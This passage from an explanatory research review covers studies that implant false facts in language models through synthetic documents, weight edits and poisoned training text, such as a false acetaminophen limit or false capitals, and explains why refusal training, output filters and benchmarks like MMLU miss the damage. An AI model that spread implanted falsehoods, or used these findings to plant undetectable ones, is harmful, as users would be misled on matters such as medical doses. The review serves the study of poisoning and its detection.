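*Internal representation* concerns whether the model encodes the claim the way it encodes true statements. The test uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. The probe computes S(w·h + b), where h is the vector at the last token of a statement and S is the same function as in the KTO penalty. Training adjusts w and b on statements whose truth is known, until the result is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. An implanted fact counts as believed if the probe classifies the false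 version as true and the true version as false.

In the behavioural tests, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the real world or one in which the false fact was true. The scores exclude answers that did not clearly fit either.

### Prompting, weight editing and document training

The study compared SDF with two other ways of introducing a false fact. The first was a persuasive system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message), which the researchers chose as the best of 20 such prompts. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer method related to the rank-one edit, which they applied separately to each statement in the invented world.

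AlphaEdit did badly on all three measures. It often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest. But the test suited it poorly, because the method links a short subject to a short object, and many of these claims don't fit that form. So the result doesn't show that an edit to a single number, such as a dose limit, would be equally shallow.

Models trained on documents used the false fact and defended it when challenged, except when the claim was egregious. Prompted models often dropped it when challenged. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. After being warned that its training had included something false, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and edited models gave the real result.

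In another invented world, traders unconsciously placed orders at prices derived from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked each model to estimate the tuition income of university programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the invented research as a cause of growing demand and estimated $66 million, while the edited model left it out and estimated about $23 million. The prompted model also estimated $23 million, though it did mention the false theory. One transcript per method is too little evidence to conclude that the falsehood raised the estimate, but the SDF model clearly used it to answer a question that was only indirectly related.

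More reasoning time made little difference. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. It switched positions in at most 10% of its reasoning, even when it wrote up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but settled on the false figure of 450°F.

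Slocum and colleagues tested whether the SDF models were only playing along by comparing them with an ordinary model told to pretend that the false claims were true. The pretending model scored well on plain questions, but its score fell sharply when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where the false answer would cause real harm, it gave up subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff much more often than the SDF model did.

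Evidence in the prompt was more effective than argument at moving SDF models back towards the truth. They moved a long way when a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account. But an unaltered model moved about as far towards the falsehood when the search returned the false account, so the effect reflects how strongly models follow search results in general.

The probes classified most implanted facts as true in both prompted and SDF models. A probe can therefore classify a falsehood as true even when the model abandons it in an argument, so this test alone is weak evidence that a fact is firmly held.

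A stricter version used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, even on subjects left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed every false event from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

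Sutradhar and Roger provide a partial independent check. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each and translated the vectors in the middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly when an SDF model processed falsehoods it had not trained on, but not when it processed the one it had trained on. The SDF models also lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the fictional mineral orrenite, so by this measure document training changes more than the targeted fact.

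*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that training a model to believe a fact doesn't guarantee that it does. Checking an implanted belief is as hard as checking any other belief, and role-play or sensitivity to context could still explain any of these results. The pretence tests make simple role-play less likely here, but they can't rule out a model that behaves one way in every situation the researchers tried and another way elsewhere.

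### Why egregious falsehoods are brittle

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the model a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Its answer depended on the task, so the model did not believe the law under the definition used here.

To predict how successfully each false claim could be implanted, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to choose between the false version and the true one before any training, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false version. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures. The model's own rating of how plausible each claim sounded predicted success less well.

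A likely reason is the amount of knowledge that contradicts the claim. In the simplified calculation p = M/(M + N), N is the number of true statements of the same fact, which is large for the inverse square law because physics texts state it very often. The orbits of planets and satellites, among other things, also depend on the law, so an inverse cube law would contradict many other facts the model has learned. A golfer's decision in 2022 has few consequences that a model would have learned.

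More varied text partly makes up for this. In one test, the researchers kept the length of training constant but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000. Belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open questions, while belief in more plausible claims held up well. Across several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

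Chen and colleagues found that commonsense falsehoods are easier to implant than obscure ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. But there are problems with the wording of their questions, and their example about microchips in vaccines is a rumour that many web pages repeat, so a model may assign it a higher probability than a new law of gravity.

### False labels and pretending

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document. In the short version, they wrote that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. In a longer one, they identified the false parts, and in another they attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference for the others, although the model readily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them.

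An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. In this experiment, each training conversation began with a statement that the facts were false and that the model must act as if they were true. Once the researchers removed that instruction, the model no longer believed the claims in any category. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims and weakened belief on the hardest test, but it did not completely prevent belief in the other claims.

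The researchers suggest that a model told to pretend learns the falsehood as part of a role, so its normal answers do not change, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the result depends on whether the model plays a role during training, and a label it could understand is not enough to make it do so.

These experiments are relevant to web data, where false claims often appear under a warning or inside a correction. They do not show that fact-checking articles teach models the errors they discuss, because a fact-check normally argues against the claim and states the truth, while the documents in these experiments supported the falsehood throughout and were only preceded by a short warning.

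### Guess the Capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model's direct answer predicts a decision that depends on the same fact. They trained models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and control models on the same number of statements naming the true capital. Neither set of models saw the test during training.

The test is a game on a board of eight city cards. The model never sees the whole board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule then picks a card from its answers. Because the rule never changes, only the model's answers can change the choice. Here is a board for France, laid out according to the rules of the game. The entries are the answers that would be correct if that card were the capital:

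| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lima | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Madrid | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Vienna | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Oslo | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cairo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
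| Rome | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Question 1, for instance, asks whether the capital of France is one of Paris, Madrid, Vienna and Cairo. The rule picks the card whose row has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers, and breaks ties using the model's probabilities. Any two rows differ in exactly four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result.

Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. A model that consistently treats Berlin as the capital produces Berlin's row. Suppose instead that a model's answers match Berlin on questions 1 and 2 but Paris on 5 and 6. Those answers have two mismatches each with Paris, Berlin and Lima. If the model also gets question 4 wrong, the rule picks Lima, even though nobody taught the model to name that city.

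To keep a general habit of answering "true" from affecting the game, Tian and Rizoiu ask about each group of four cities and also about the other four. If ℓ is the log probability of "true" minus that of "false", the probability of a yes is

p = S(½[ℓ(group) − ℓ(other four)])

The subtraction cancels any constant preference for one word.

### What models state and what they choose

The direct probe compares the probabilities of the false capital and the true one as endings for five kinds of sentence. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. Their choices in the game changed far less:

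| Model | False capital favoured on direct probes | False card chosen in the game, control → poisoned | True card chosen in the game, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
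| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

False choices rose by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the matched controls, and accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The additional errors therefore include many choices of cards that were neither true nor planted. Mixed answers, as in the Lima example, can produce these errors. This explanation fits the smallest model, whose accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one and rose slightly on the rest. It fits Gemma less well, because in a separate run with fewer false statements Gemma became worse at both kinds of question, which suggests more general damage.

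Part of the gap arises because the probe scores a narrow preference for the false answer the same as a strong one. The training text for the two smallest models also contained 465 true statements about each capital. The simplified calculation gives the false answer a probability of 1,000/1,465, or 68%. In separate runs with the same recipe, Tian and Rizoiu measured average preferences of 61% and 57%. A model with such a preference would name the false capital first every time, even though it favored it only slightly over the true one.

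That can't be the whole explanation, because in two single runs with the true statements removed, shifts from the true card to the false one exceeded ordinary disagreement between clean models by only 4.2 and 1.5 points. The gap already appears in the individual questions. On one question that separates the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. If its four separating answers were independent, at least three would favour the false capital about 21% of the time, close to the 21.3% in the table. The same rough calculation gives 3% for the next larger model, which chose the false card on 5.6% of boards. So most of the difference arises between naming a capital and judging whether it belongs to a group.

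A correct direct answer did not guarantee that a model would keep choosing the true card either. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the smallest model's 63 switches from the true card to the false one, and 12 of the next model's 18. In the smallest model, the true capital had originally been tens of millions of times as probable per token as the false one in these cases. After poisoning it was only about 1.2 times as probable, but the probe recorded a pass both times.

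Whether a model reasons from a false capital it has learned can depend on how the question is asked. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models with 1.5 billion weights for the currency used in a country's capital. One model had learned that Chile's capital is Berlin. When it gave only the currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions, models gave an answer that matched the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they didn't. A model can recall a country's currency without considering its capital, so the correct short answers are not evidence that the model had rejected the falsehood.

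### The bushfire story

The capitals are artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts in January 2020 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The number came from a police update, which reported legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences. Of these people, 24 were charged over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

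The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion weights, in the appendix. The false passages made up 1.76% of 256,000 training tokens. The researchers then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings, mostly without mentioning arson. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

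Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. They did so in seven of nine public briefings. Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the original figure would have missed eight of the 15 assertions. The results varied across the three training runs, which produced two, five and eight assertions in 12 answers each.

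The posts had changed both the number and the legal description. To separate the two, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that combined either number with either description, and asked four questions in each of three runs:

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
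| 183 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The story came from the wording, even when the correct number appeared next to it. The samples are small, but a second set of 12 questions gave the same pattern. The claim of an arrest appeared in no answers after the charges wording, and in 14 and 16 out of 36 after the arrest wording.

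The false number still affected decisions after models had mostly stopped repeating it. In the original experiment, the researchers asked models how many people faced charges over deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. As training went on, replies giving the false figure of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed to 133, which is still too high. The false posts worsened a model that was already unreliable, since the controls made 68 wrong decisions after neutral training and 48 after corrected training. No final model gave the true figure.

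### Retraining on the truth

An obvious remedy is to train the poisoned model on true statements, but further training on unrelated text doesn't correct the false facts. In one experiment, more training on geography that left out the affected countries raised the number of answers beginning with a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In the main correction experiment, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones. After 2,048 training steps on the true statements, the poisoned models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the true card on only 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% for random choice among eight cards. Clean models given the same correction picked it on 88.4% of boards.

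The false capitals had not returned, as the corrected models chose the planted card on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers were no longer informative. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't. They also did badly on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where believing either one leads to the same answer.

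Before the correction, these poisoned models had picked the true card on 81.1% to 93.5% of boards. The correction therefore destroyed an ability that had largely survived the poisoning. It lowered accuracy by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 percentage points in the three runs, compared with the same amount of training on unrelated text and after subtracting the equivalent difference for clean models.

The models lost much less accuracy when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. After correction, they preferred the right capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some runs did better than the corrected clean models and others did worse. However, the poisoning still had some effect. When told to use the false capital, these models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected clean models.

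The evidence for the collapse comes from three runs on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tian and Rizoiu tried other models and other kinds of fact, but the clean controls in those experiments also failed the game at some stage, so the effect of poisoning can't be separated from that of extra training. The two correction experiments also differed in other ways besides whether they included true statements. The results are a good reason to test a repaired model on tasks as well as questions, but they don't establish that truthful retraining usually breaks a model.

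### How the two studies fit together

The contrast between firm and shallow false facts is smaller than it looks, because the two teams implanted different kinds of claim. The claim that Berlin is the capital of France contradicts basic geography, so Slocum and colleagues would probably class it as egregious, and they too found that egregious claims failed on the harder tests. The arson story is closer to their false accounts of past events, which were implanted much more successfully, and it did spread into answers to open questions.

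The training text also differed. Tian and Rizoiu taught the capitals with five sentence patterns repeated many times. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Given that result, one would expect training on the capitals to produce high scores on direct probes but only a weak effect on decisions. Neither team ran its tests on models trained in the other's way, so it is unknown how much the claim, the text and the size of the model each matter.

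Differences in measurement also widen the gap between the results. Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers, which can make a belief look firmer than it would to a user who saw every answer. Guess the Capital records a choice for every board, so confusion counts as an error. Still, evidence weakened even the more firmly held falsehoods. When Tian and Rizoiu's prompts supplied the correct legal categories, the arrest claims disappeared from all 12 answers, and a web search had similarly moved the SDF models back towards the truth.

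Half of the documents in an SDF run support one falsehood, and the researchers tested the models without any further post-training, so the strongest results apply to an attacker who controls the fine-tuning and distributes the model. The bushfire passages came to about 4,500 tokens, which a handful of accounts could write. They implanted the story when they made up 1.76% of a very short training run on a small model, but how much of it would survive a developer's full pipeline is still unknown.

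## Why refusal training and standard tests miss the damage

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests and then score it on safety and capability benchmarks. An implanted fact can get through both steps because refusal training doesn't address the fact and very few benchmark questions depend on it.

### A question that calls for no refusal

In refusal training, developers collect requests for things like weapon instructions and pair each one with a reply that declines. They usually add harmless requests with helpful replies, so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. The model learns from these examples which kinds of request to decline. Questions about the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen are not among them, and a developer would treat a refusal to answer one as a fault.

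Suppose two models receive this question. One gives the limit as 4,000 mg, and the other gives it as 8,000 mg because an attacker implanted that figure. The decision to refuse depends on the request, which is the same for both, so if the clean model should answer, the altered one should too. Even flawless refusal training would therefore not block the false answer.

Content rules don't help either. They describe kinds of text, such as instructions for violence or abuse of a minority, and an answer with "8,000 mg" is the same kind of text as an answer with "4,000 mg". A rule would have to state the correct limit to separate the two, and no policy could list every fact a model might get wrong.

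Refusal training sometimes comes too early to have any effect, as when Chen and colleagues edited models that had already gone through safety training. When a false claim comes from poisoned pretraining data, later training can weaken it, as Graf and colleagues found with brand preferences. But they trained on chat and safety examples together, so their results don't show whether the refusals contributed.

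### What safety benchmarks count

Many safety benchmarks are lists of forbidden requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses or obeys. These tests detect damage to refusals, such as the damage Han and colleagues caused by editing a Llama-3 chat model. But an implanted false dose limit would not change the score, because asking for the right dose is not a forbidden request.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran a toxic language benchmark, ToxiGen, on PoisonGPT, their model with the implanted false fact about the moon landing. ToxiGen contains hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. The original and altered models' scores differed by 0.1 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the edit was precise, because ToxiGen has nothing to do with space travel. The score could have stayed the same even if the edit had ruined the model's answers to every question about the moon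 landings.

TruthfulQA, published in 2022 by Lin, Hilton and Evans, is more relevant because it scores truth. Its 817 questions test whether a model has picked up common misconceptions, such as those about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An attacker's claim may be new, like the 8,000 mg limit, so the test may not include it. A test of misconceptions might cover the claim if it is an old rumour, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", one of the falsehoods that Chen and colleagues injected.

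Churina and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on models in which they had planted answers to general-knowledge questions. Even where the models gave the planted answer most of the time, their average TruthfulQA scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original models' scores. These scores had little room to fall, since the original models scored only 24.2% and 25.8%, which is close to guessing if the researchers used the multiple-choice version.

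### Filters that read the answer

Many products also run a classifier over the answer before the user sees it. Unlike refusal training, this filter could in principle catch the false dose, because the clean model's answer contains "4,000" and the altered model's contains "8,000". But training a classifier to spot threats or sexual material doesn't teach it to tell a correct dose from a false one.

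In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues suggest that safeguards may miss medical falsehoods because many rely too heavily on "red flag" cues, such as banned vocabulary, instead of a more abstract definition of harm. An article that plays down a drug's side effects, for example, may not contain any banned words. The researchers formed this hypothesis after an OpenAI model wrote their false articles despite its safeguards, and they did not test it systematically.

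A classifier that can tell whether a dose is correct is a fact-checker. Han and colleagues propose having a second language model judge an answer's credibility, or checking the answer against a medical knowledge base. The second model must not have learned the same falsehood. If the attacker edited the weights of one copy of a model, a model from another developer would probably be unaffected. False web pages are a greater problem, because several developers may have trained models on them.

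### Training for honesty

Honesty, in its narrow sense, means saying what one believes. A model implanted with a false limit of 8,000 mg meets that standard when it repeats the figure, so training it to report its beliefs faithfully would not correct the answer.

Developers can also train a model to admit when it is unsure. This would help if false training text made the model hesitant, but results from Churina and colleagues suggest it mostly doesn't. As the share of false text rose, planted answers replaced correct ones, while the share of answers that matched neither stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. This last share is a crude measure of hesitation because it also includes badly formed replies.

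Another kind of training rewards answers that agree with a trusted reference. This can correct falsehoods that the reference covers, but there is less reason to expect it to correct others. The false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu implanted survived further training that left those countries out.

Routine task requests can also stop models from correcting false premises that they correct in isolation, according to *Knowing but not correcting* (2026), which Tian and Rizoiu cite. If a user asked for a patient leaflet based on an 8,000 mg limit, a model might write it without correcting the figure, even though it would give 4,000 mg when asked directly. This failure doesn't require an attack, but it means that a model that answers direct questions correctly may still write inaccurate documents.

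### One fact among 14,042 questions

Capability benchmarks do test factual knowledge, but they spread their questions over many subjects. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Suppose that an implanted fact turns five correct answers into wrong ones. The score falls by

5 / 14,042 ≈ 0.00036, or 0.036 percentage points

For a model with accuracy p on a random sample of n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 70%, this gives

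√(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0039, or 0.39 percentage points

The loss is less than a tenth of the standard error. An examiner with only the two models' overall scores would need to see a gap of about 1.1 points, or 150 questions, to reject chance as the explanation at the usual 5% level.

A paired test is more sensitive because it counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these differences were due to chance, each would be equally likely to favour either model, so the probability that all n favour the same model would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 6.3% for five differences and 3.1% for six. At the usual 5% threshold, a paired test could therefore detect six lost answers among 14,042, but only if the two models were both right or both wrong on every other question.

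Standard tests can miss the damage from a false fact because retraining changes many other answers too. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on documents that correctly place the spleen on the left side of the body, and another on mirrored documents that place it on the right. On MMLU, only the truthful copy answered 232 questions correctly, and only the poisoned copy answered another 202 correctly. With these 434 differences, a paired test would detect the damage only if losses outnumbered gains by about 41. In a similar experiment, they taught one copy that Spain's capital is Madrid and another that it is Beijing. Those copies differed on 1,492 questions, which raises the required gap to about 76.

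Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and only two of those ask about its location. The poisoned model answered both correctly, although it preferred the false location on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about the organ's position. MMLU therefore failed to reveal the change even though it tested the altered fact. The model may have learned the falsehood only shallowly, since the 12 questions covered the same spatial relations as the training documents. The multiple-choice format may also have helped it answer correctly. Other MMLU questions may depend on the spleen's position without naming it, and a word search would miss them.

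Han and colleagues used perplexity, which is even less sensitive to a single fact. Perplexity is e raised to the average of the penalty −log p over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a test text of 100,000 tokens states the acetaminophen limit once, and an attack lowers the probability of "4,000" there from 0.9 to 0.01. The penalty on that token rises by 4.5, so the average rises by 0.000045, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.00045. An unchanged perplexity is good evidence that the model still writes fluently, but it is very weak evidence that a particular fact is still correct.

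### Scores before and after the attacks

The attack studies mostly found small changes on standard tests, with one large exception. Unless the table states otherwise, scores are percentages and changes are in percentage points:

| Study and attack | Benchmark | Before → after | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin, one edit to GPT-J-6B | ToxiGen, toxic language | Difference of 0.1 points | None given |
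| Han and colleagues, edits to four models | Perplexity | Unchanged | No figures in the main article |
| Chen and colleagues, single ROME edits to Llama3-8b | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.40 → 61.12 | ±0.89 over five edits |
| The same edits | NaturalQuestions, general knowledge | 35.81 → 35.24 | ±0.60 |
| The same edits | GSM8K, school mathematics | 99.60 → 99.56 | ±0.15 |
| The same edits | NLI, whether one sentence implies another | 85.00 → 84.96 | ±0.41 |
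| Alber and colleagues, false medical articles in pretraining | Five medical and two general tests | About the same as clean models | Depends on the test; see below |
| Churina and colleagues, three-billion-weight model | HellaSwag, commonsense | 52.9 → 36.7–40.8 | ±0.8–5.8 across checkpoints |
| The same model | TruthfulQA | 24.2 → 23.6–25.5 | ±0.3–2.2 |
| The same model | HH-RLHF, human preferences | 48.7 → 48.2–48.6 | ±0.1–0.3 |
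| Churina and colleagues, seven-billion-weight model | HellaSwag | 57.9 → 30.9–36.5 | ±0.8–9.2 |
| The same model | TruthfulQA | 25.8 → 24.6–25.9 | ±0.7–1.9 |
| The same model | HH-RLHF | 48.9 → 48.2–48.4 | ±0.1–0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. The ranges for Churina and colleagues cover the average scores at four shares of false text.

When Chen and colleagues used ROME to correct errors instead of planting them, the BoolQ score fell to 59.92%, a larger drop than the malicious edits caused. A lower score therefore can't be used to tell whether an edit was malicious. Fine-tuning in a false fact also had little effect, with scores of 62.00% on BoolQ and 35.20% on NaturalQuestions.

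The tests in that study could not have detected much damage. The article doesn't state how many questions each test used, but the BoolQ, GSM8K and NLI scores are all consistent with samples of 500. At that size, the standard error on BoolQ would be about 2.2 points. The GSM8K score is surprisingly high for an eight-billion-parameter model, so the scoring may have been lenient.

A test on the affected subject can reveal damage that other tests miss. In the same model, injecting a single gender-biased sentence clearly changed the score on a bias benchmark, while edits of that kind had almost no effect on general knowledge or reasoning.

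Alber and colleagues used more medical questions than the other groups. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of questions:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Effect of one changed answer | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions from medical board exams | 1,273 | 0.08 points | 1.4 points |
| MedMCQA | Questions from medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 0.02 points | 0.8 points |
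| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe, given a research abstract | 500 | 0.20 points | 2.2 points |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Multiple-choice questions | 272 | 0.37 points | 3.0 points |
| MMLU professional medicine | Multiple-choice questions | 265 | 0.38 points | 3.1 points |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a story passage | 5,153 | 0.02 points | 0.7 points |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 10,042 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

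In every row, changing one answer moves the score by much less than the standard error. A small medical test gives each question more weight, but its score is also less precise. PubMedQA supplies the abstract that contains the evidence, so a model can answer correctly without using its stored medical knowledge. LAMBADA and HellaSwag aren't medical tests.

The models' small size is another reason for caution. Models with only 1.3 billion weights probably score close to guessing on exams for doctors, in which case poisoning could not lower their scores much. The matching scores fit the dilution argument, but they are weaker evidence that a strong medical model would score as well after the same attack.

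Han and colleagues suggest that a shared repository could require updated models to pass automated medical tests. This would guard against general damage, but if the tests resembled those in the table, a model with one false dose limit would probably still pass.

### A large fall in commonsense scores

HellaSwag is the exception among the before-and-after results. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, the average HellaSwag scores of the three-billion-weight model fell by 12 to 16 points, and those of the seven-billion-weight model by 21 to 27 points. The lowest average, 30.9%, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four continuations. A developer who compared this model with the original would notice the drop.

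The researchers attribute the drop to the false content, but in the three-billion-weight model most of it seems to come from prolonged training on a narrow collection of short texts. A control model of that size, trained on the same schedule but on text without false answers, lost about 15 to 17 points by the later checkpoints. The poisoned models had lost about 17 or 18 points at their lowest checkpoints, whether 10% or 100% of the text was false. The researchers report no such control for the larger model, so its greater loss could have either cause.

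The statistical tests in the study don't settle the question. Churina and colleagues compared the original score with those of seven or eight checkpoints and treated the checkpoints as separate observations. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each continues from the one before, so their scores can be very similar without showing what a second run would produce. In some conditions, this similarity led to extremely small P values and a standardised effect size as large as −45.

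Poisoning barely changed scores on the preference test HH-RLHF. Six of the eight poisoned conditions showed statistically significant differences from the original models before correction for multiple tests, but the scores had fallen by at most 0.7 points. The original models scored just under 50%. If the test involves choosing which of two replies people preferred, that is no better than chance, so a stable score isn't evidence that the models kept good judgement.

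After poisoning, the larger model's score on a formal logic test called BBEH Logic rose from 47.2% to between 73.3% and 81.4%, while the smaller model's fell from 86.0% to about 80%. The larger model's original score was oddly far below the smaller one's. It may have had trouble with the answer format, and further training may have fixed that without improving its logic. The researchers suggest instead that poisoning reduced interference from the meaning of the words, but they did not test this directly.

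Their results from Garak, a toolkit that probes models for safety weaknesses, also changed a great deal when all the training texts were false, but it is unclear whether they got better or worse. In the three-billion-weight model, the pass rate on malware probes rose from 12.9% to 86.7%. The researchers list this among the worst deteriorations, although a higher pass rate normally means that a model resisted more often. The pass rate on a well-known family of jailbreaks fell from 23.9% to 3.8%. Heavily trained models in this study often replied with irrelevant forum chatter, which might pass a malware probe even if the model is no safer.

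### False training compared with truthful training

Tian and Rizoiu used matched controls to separate the effect of a falsehood from the effect of training. In the spleen experiment, each copy of Qwen3.5-9B read 337,446 tokens, with the same number of occurrences of "left" and "right". The difference between a poisoned model and the original then has two parts:

poisoned − original = (truthful − original) + (poisoned − truthful)

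The first part is the effect of training on that kind of text at all. The second is the effect of making the text false. These are the MMLU scores:

| Experiment | Original | After true text | After false text | False minus original | False minus true (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% | −4.39 | −0.31 (−0.86 to +0.24) |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% | −8.01 | −0.21 (−0.51 to +0.09) |
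| Capital of Spain, with five examples in the prompt | 72.07% | 73.24% | 72.08% | +0.01 | −1.16 (−1.65 to −0.66) |

In the first experiment, accuracy fell 4.39 points from the original model, but truthful training alone lowered it by about 4.07 points, and the interval for the remaining difference includes zero. Comparing only with the original model would therefore wrongly attribute the whole drop to the falsehood. For the spleen, truthful training accounts for more than 97% of the decline. Models commonly lose accuracy on old material during new training, and the false statements added little to that loss.

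The third row suggests that MMLU can sometimes register the effect of a falsehood. When the prompt contained five example questions with answers, the poisoned model scored almost the same as the original, while the truthful model did better than both. The loss therefore appeared only in the matched comparison with the truthful model. Tian and Rizoiu ran this test after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating on new models.

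The intervals in the table reflect the choice of questions, not the randomness of training. Two further pairs of models for each experiment show how much results can vary between training runs. In the spleen runs, the difference between false and true training stayed between −0.21 and −0.04 points. In the capital runs, it was −0.31, −0.35 and +10.4. The last figure is large because the truthful model in that pair had dropped to 61.1%, far below the others, not because training on the false claim about Beijing helped.

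Even the order of the answer options matters. On the subject Moral Scenarios, the gap between the first pair of capital models ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points when the researchers rearranged the options. Truthful training had made the model more likely to choose the last option, and it picked D on 40.6% of MMLU questions, compared with 24.2% before training and 28.8% after false training. To avoid this kind of error, Alber and colleagues averaged their models' probabilities over every ordering.

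A smaller experiment on capitals shows most clearly why matched controls are needed. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B to answer decision questions with the letter A or B, and 648 of its 768 replies were invalid. A control model trained on true capitals gave no valid replies at all, so the invalid replies are not evidence of damage from false facts. Most of the invalid replies from both models repeated passages from the background text, which suggests that the models had memorised a small set of documents repeated too often in training.

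### Losses in single subjects

An overall score can hide large changes in individual subjects. A model trained on a false capital for Spain scored lower than the original model in 49 of MMLU's 57 subjects, and one trained on a false position for the spleen scored lower in 56. Some of the losses seem to match the subject of the planted falsehood. Global Facts fell by 12.0 points in the capital experiment and 2.0 in the spleen experiment, while College Medicine fell by 0.6 points in the capital experiment and 9.2 in the spleen experiment.

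Such a pattern can mislead a tester about what the attacker changed. In Anatomy, the original model answered 106 of the 135 questions correctly, and the model trained on the false spleen position answered 85, a loss of 15.6 points. The model trained on *true* statements about the spleen answered 84. A tester could tell from the drop that someone had trained the model on this subject, but not that the text was false.

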